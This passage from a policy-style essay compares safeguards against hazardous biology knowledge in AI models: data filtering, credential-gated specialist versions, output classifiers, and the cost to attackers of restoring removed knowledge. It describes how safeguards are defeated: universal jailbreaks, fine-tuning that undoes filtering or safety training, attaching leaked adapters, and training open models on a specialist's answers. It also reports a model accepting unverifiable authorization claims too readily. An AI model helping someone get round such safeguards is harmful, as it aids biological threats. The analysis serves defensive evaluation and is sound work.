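One result from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 supports Wei's position here. Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein language models, even though Anthropic had not trained its models for the task and the answers came from unpublished experiments. A narrow filter would remove little of an ability that comes from reasoning about ordinary biology. But Anthropic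 did not run the test on a filtered model, so nobody knows how much of the ability a broad filter would have removed.

Neither side has published the experiment that would settle this, a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models near the frontier on realistic laboratory planning, with search tools available to both. O'Brien wanted to study how the effect of filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. Anthropic has the computing power and could also publish its existing results.

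### Matching credentials to categories of output

Anthropic's programmes divide users into a few large groups. Wybitul's 2025 paper, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes finer divisions. Users would have verified credentials, such as an affiliation with a research institute. A classifier would assign each of the model's answers to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release the answer only if the user's credentials met that category's requirements.

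Suppose a virologist and a security engineer both ask how a virus enters a cell. Both would receive a textbook-level answer, but only the virologist would receive one that goes into advanced virology. The security engineer would likewise get answers about exploits that the system withholds from the virologist. Sorting answers rather than questions helps because a question can sound innocent when its answer is hazardous, or the reverse.

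The credentials have to come from outside the conversation, because a model can't check a user's claim to be a vaccine researcher and may accept it too readily. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

A classifier that is much smaller than the model it monitors may be unable to interpret an advanced answer. Wybitul therefore suggests building the classifier into the model as small expert modules trained with gradient routing. Unlike in GRAM, the virology module would stay in the public version, and the software would use it to detect when an answer draws on virology. The detector would improve along with the model. Because the virology knowledge would also stay, the scheme would strengthen the safeguard on a single model but not produce a hazard-filtered one.

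This part of the proposal is theoretical, and Wybitul leaves open how to verify users, choose the categories and build the system. If absorption works as poorly as the less favourable experiments suggest, the model could answer using virology stored elsewhere in the weights, without activating the module. The categories are easier to adopt, since any developer with output classifiers could start with those. However good the technology, credentials can establish who someone is but not what they intend to do.

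### What this arrangement saves

The developer pays for one training run and one round of post-training. Adding a profile takes no further training of the main model, so the 16 combinations of four fields cost about as much to train as one. Vetted users can presumably share chips with the public, which avoids having a specialist model that sits idle most of the time. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for both versions of 5.2.

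Unlike filtering, this approach needs classifiers to check the traffic and specialists to keep attacking and retraining those classifiers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses can't accept that. The company has since developed a system in which customers store this data themselves, and it has let eligible customers do without retention until the system is ready.

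Vetted users automatically get the public model's general capabilities, because Mythos is the same model and no late training has damaged it. It also can't fall behind the public model, even though Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026.

Access to the specialist capabilities came slowly, however. At the June launch, Anthropic promised biology access within weeks, but in September it was still describing its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Nigeria could not have used it. By November the company had expanded both programmes. The delays came from vetting and coordination with the US government, so a separately trained specialist would probably have faced them too.

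### What happens when a safeguard fails

Somebody who jailbreaks Fable gets access to the same knowledge that Mythos users have, whereas a hazard-filtered model has learned little about the filtered field even if it is jailbroken. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, would give access to Fable's knowledge of every field at once.

Anthropic found no universal jailbreak in its tests before the June launch. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period. For version 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

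A thousand hours of testing without a success is weaker evidence than it may seem. If testers found a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000. The public has far more time, and some people have more to gain than a bounty. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

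Theft of the weights would be worse with one model than with two, because the thief would get the unfiltered model and could run it without classifiers. With two models, the developer could keep the specialist on a few closely guarded machines, and a thief who took only the public weights would still have to restore the missing knowledge.

Sharing one set of weights can also expose the public version to restrictions aimed at the specialist's abilities. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* links the ban to cybersecurity concerns and reports that the government lifted it after some weeks but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved US organisations. It is unknown whether a Fable without the cybersecurity knowledge would have stayed available, but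 because the two versions shared the same weights, Anthropic could only argue that its safeguards were strong enough.

Mistakes are easier to correct in this arrangement than in a filtered model. Two months after the launch, Anthropic restored public access to most everyday biology by retraining a classifier. If it had filtered that biology out of the training data, it would have had to teach the model the subject. A classifier that misses something dangerous is also quicker to fix than a data filter, because a hazardous document that gets past the filter has already changed the model's weights by the time anyone notices. However, fixing the classifier can't undo answers that users have already received.

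## How each option affects an attacker's cost of restoring removed knowledge

Anyone with a hazard-filtered model's weights can try to teach it what the filter removed. Branching depends on this being possible, and if the developer can do it cheaply, others with the same base model and similar text should be able to as well.

Restoring the removed knowledge may cost an attacker even less than it costs the developer. The developer has to pay for rehearsal and another round of post-training to keep the specialist good at general tasks, while an attacker with a single project can accept a model that has become worse at everything else. In the earlier branching example, two-thirds of the extra training was rehearsal. Without it, the cost falls from 2.25% of a pretraining run to 0.75%, or from $11 million to about $3.7 million for a $490 million run. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*,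 the cost is closer to $50.

### What the developer has and an attacker may lack

The developer's clearest advantage over an attacker is having the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the text they removed. An attacker would have to collect similar material, which is easy for protein data but harder for knowledge that is scattered or unpublished. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

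Restricting the data could therefore help. Maiwald and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that their protein models needed data from a viral family to do well on it. However, the restrictions would have to cover every family that matters, because leaving retroviruses out of the restoring data made knowledge of the other families no harder to restore.

Performance on the most worrying viruses was also among the cheapest to restore. At 650 million weights, performance on listed pathogens returned for about $4 to $6, compared with $14 to $15 for a group of bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses. Performance on influenza A and on unlisted human viruses had already returned by the first check, after at most $2 of training.

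The need for compute gives the developer an advantage over an attacker only when the model is large. Almost anyone can afford $50, but few individuals can spend millions of dollars or get enough chips to train a model with a trillion weights, though companies and governments can.

A lack of skill is less of a barrier to attackers than it used to be. Maiwald and colleagues note that AI agents can increasingly fine-tune language models for people who may not know how. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tamper resistance is mostly a question of cost once an attacker has a model that can do the engineering. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a related test in which agents try to recreate published biological tools from limited information. AISI expects agents to get better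 at this.

Post-training may be the developer's longest-lasting advantage over an attacker. A developer can give its specialist model a full round of reinforcement learning after teaching it virology. An attacker would probably start from the finished public model and add the missing text afterwards. The attacker's model might recall the facts but be worse at using them to plan. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, since the recovery experiments described so far used models without such post-training.

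### Why researchers disagree about whether filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, and Roland and colleagues call it robust. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the same protein research, is slightly more cautious and says "not necessarily durable". Much of the disagreement comes from how much training each group gave the attacker:

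| Experiment | Pretraining tokens | Tokens used to restore the field | Share of pretraining | When the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM test, 800 million weights | 16 billion | 0.5 million | 0.003% | At the best result from a fixed sample |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion weights | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.06% | After two passes over the papers |
| Protein models, 3 billion weights | 315 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | When the model matched its unfiltered twin |

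O'Brien and colleagues would have stopped after about 17 million tokens if they had used the same share as the GRAM test. With the protein experiment's share, they would have continued to between 1.4 and 2.3 billion tokens, for roughly $230 to $380. It is unclear whether their filtered model would have caught up by then.

The groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited, and expect that more data or compute would restore some of the ability even in a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks can show only a lower bound on the worst case. They call filtering tamper-resistant in comparison with post-training safeguards, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo. Maiwald and colleagues agree with that comparison, and call strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. They also call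 it "not durable" because an attacker with modest resources and the right data can reverse it.

A test that stops after a fixed amount of fine-tuning can't distinguish a safeguard that stops an attack from one that only delays it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) showed this for safety training in *A Few Steps Further*. They tested six defences on four open-weight models and continued harmful fine-tuning for three passes over the data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Longer training can have a drawback for the attacker, because some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. None of these defences was data filtering, but the same problem applies to any test that stops early.

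The percentages in the table are only a rough guide, partly because two of them include repeated text and the GRAM figure doesn't. It counts each token once, but the attacker could train on the sample up to 200 times. That would be about 100 million tokens, or 0.65% of pretraining, which is more than in the protein experiment. The best result probably came well before the 200th pass, because a model trained repeatedly on so little text soon starts memorising it.

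A share of pretraining also depends on how much unrelated text the model trained on. Qwen3-8B is slightly larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models but trained on 36 trillion tokens, so 305 million tokens would be less than 0.001% of its pretraining. The attack would still cost about the same and teach the same material. The three models in the table range from 20 to 105 pretraining tokens per weight, so this also affects the comparison between them.

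The tokens also differ. A protein token is a single amino acid, while a text token is often a whole word. The GRAM test and the protein experiment measured prediction loss, while *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions. A text model might match its unfiltered counterpart at predicting virology papers before it could answer questions about them as well as that counterpart could.

The dollar cost is therefore more useful than the percentage for judging who could carry out an attack. The cost was low in all three experiments, but all of them used small models.

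### How the cost might change with size and time

According to the essay on tamper-resistance, no such safeguard can raise an attacker's cost above that of training the same model from scratch, because nobody would pay more than that to remove it. The practical limit may be much lower, since pretraining covers much material that an attacker doesn't need.

Both costs are also falling. The essay uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper for the same performance and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3. Together they reduce costs by a factor of about 4.2 a year, though progress in algorithms is hard to extrapolate. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to remove in three years, removing it today would have to cost about $27,000 if only hardware improves, and about $740,000 at the combined rate.

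Larger models might reach these figures if the cost of restoring them rises quickly enough with size. Suppose that

cost = *c* × (*n* / *n*₀)^*p*

where *c* is the known cost for a model with *n*₀ weights and *n* is the size of the larger model. With *p* = 1, a model with ten times as many weights costs ten times as much to restore. Starting from $50 at 6.9 billion weights, a model with 700 billion weights would then cost about $5,000. To reach $27,000, *p* would have to be about 1.4, and to reach $740,000 it would have to be about 2.1.

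When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of *p*, but some are now available from the protein models. For the group of viruses that Maiwald and colleagues tracked most closely, restoring the removed knowledge took 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights, 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion. That gives a *p* of 1.5–1.9 for the first increase in size, 0.7–1.2 for the second and 1.2–1.5 over the whole range.

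The cost seems to rise somewhat faster than model size, but not fast enough to keep up with the combined rate of progress. This result is very tentative because it comes from three sizes of one kind of protein model, with a single training run at each size, and the largest is hundreds of times smaller than a frontier language model. In text models, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their training compute to recover removed knowledge, which would make *p* lower.

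The essay concludes that safeguards like these mainly give other defences more time. A cost of $10,000 would deter a curious student, but possibly not someone already prepared to pay for laboratory work.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran a related test on a much larger model before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

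The model was partly hazard-filtered. OpenAI had removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with the filters it used for GPT-4o. It had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

The fine-tuned model improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four main tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On the same tests, it was roughly level with the best open models on two, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, on a third, and clearly ahead on the fourth. The ordinary gpt-oss was also clearly ahead on the fourth. On four further tests with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 when R1 could search the web.

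OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability of open models but would not advance it significantly. This judgment contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

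Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether a skilled, well-funded team can restore what a filter removed, because they did not train the model on the documents that the filter had taken out. That training is the main step in making a specialist by branching. They list its absence among the study's limitations and say the training might have produced further gains.

It is also unclear how much knowledge the filtering had removed. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. They suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. That may be right, but the models may also have performed similarly because halving the data removed hardly any knowledge, since the remaining half covered most of the same facts. A filter that removes a whole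 field would leave an attacker much more knowledge to restore.

The comparison with other models is also out of date. Much stronger models overtook o3 long ago, so falling short of it would mean little for a model released today. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases that each add only a little risk could still make open models very dangerous.

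No developer appears to have published a similar study of a 2026 model. Moonshot would be well placed to run one, since it already has an unfiltered build of Kimi K3.1 Pro for comparison.

### What would fit the public weights

When the public model has open weights, the choice of specialist also determines what the developer must keep secret. In some designs, an attacker who obtained the secret file could apply it to the public model and immediately restore the missing knowledge.

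The table gives the file size at two bytes per weight. For the larger model, it assumes an adapter or module takes up the same share of the weights as in Roland and colleagues' experiments.

| What the developer keeps secret | Model with 800 million weights | Model with 1 trillion weights | Does it fit the public model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separately trained specialist | 1.6 GB | 2,000 GB | No |
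| A full copy branched from the public base | 1.6 GB | 2,000 GB | Partly |
| A LoRA adapter or GRAM module for one field | 0.1 GB | About 120 GB | Yes |

A separately trained specialist shares no weights with the public model. Training runs that start from different random numbers store what they learn in different ways, so an attacker cannot simply copy the specialist's knowledge of virology into the public model. An attacker who obtained the specialist would not need to, because it is a complete model, but they would have to store and run all of it, and the public weights would not help.

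A branched copy starts from the public base, so an attacker who has its weights can subtract the base weights and keep only the difference. The attacker may be able to compress that difference, as Pirchert and colleagues did with the FlexOlmo experts. How well it would work when added to the public model depends on how much post-training has changed each version since they separated.

An adapter or removable module is designed to fit the public model, so attaching it restores the removed knowledge without further training, hazardous text or expertise in biology. The attacker avoids all the obstacles discussed above, however well the filter worked. For the 800-million-weight model, the file is about the size of a short video. Each file restores only its own field, so a virology module would not bring back knowledge of cybersecurity.

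A developer could try to prevent this by changing the public weights enough that the module no longer fits. Roland and colleagues did not test how large the change would need to be. Training the public model separately would certainly work, but the developer would then have to pay for the second training run that modules are meant to avoid.

A shared base may help attackers even if the module stays secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A specialist made of a public base and a small module shares most of its weights with the public model, so outsiders could study those weights at leisure and then try any weaknesses they found on the hosted specialist.

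Even if the developer keeps its adapter file secret, outsiders can make their own adapter for an open base model. Tse and colleagues warn that one team can publish its result for everybody. Only that team then has to do the work of restoring the knowledge, whichever kind of specialist the developer chose. A developer releasing open weights should therefore consider what the most capable team willing to publish its work could do.

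### What remains when the weights are closed

If the weights stay on the developer's servers, an outsider can't attach a module to the model or train it further, so how the developer builds the specialist makes much less difference to an attacker.

A developer may still sell a fine-tuning service, in which customers upload examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. A customer could use this to restore removed knowledge, but would have to send the hazardous text to the developer, which can screen it with the same classifier that filtered the pretraining data. An unfiltered model is harder to protect because the customer only needs to weaken its refusals, and examples that do this don't have to contain any virology. Filtering should make the service easier to police, though the classifier would probably miss any kinds of document it missed in pretraining.

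An attacker can also train another model on the specialist's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model on apparently harmless answers from a frontier model can partly get around the frontier model's safeguards.

A filtered public model is a poor source of such answers because it knows little about the removed field. The specialist is a much better source. Its answers could be clearer and better organised than the original papers, so a dishonest vetted user might gradually collect the equivalent of a good textbook for training an open model. This risk exists regardless of how the developer made the specialist.

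The developer can limit the risk by monitoring how much text each user generates. The papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack contain about 150 million tokens. At $40 per million, the current price of output from Anthropic's Mythos, generating that much text would cost about $6,000 and would be easy to notice if it all came from one account. But a smaller, carefully chosen set might be enough, and generating it would look much more like ordinary research.
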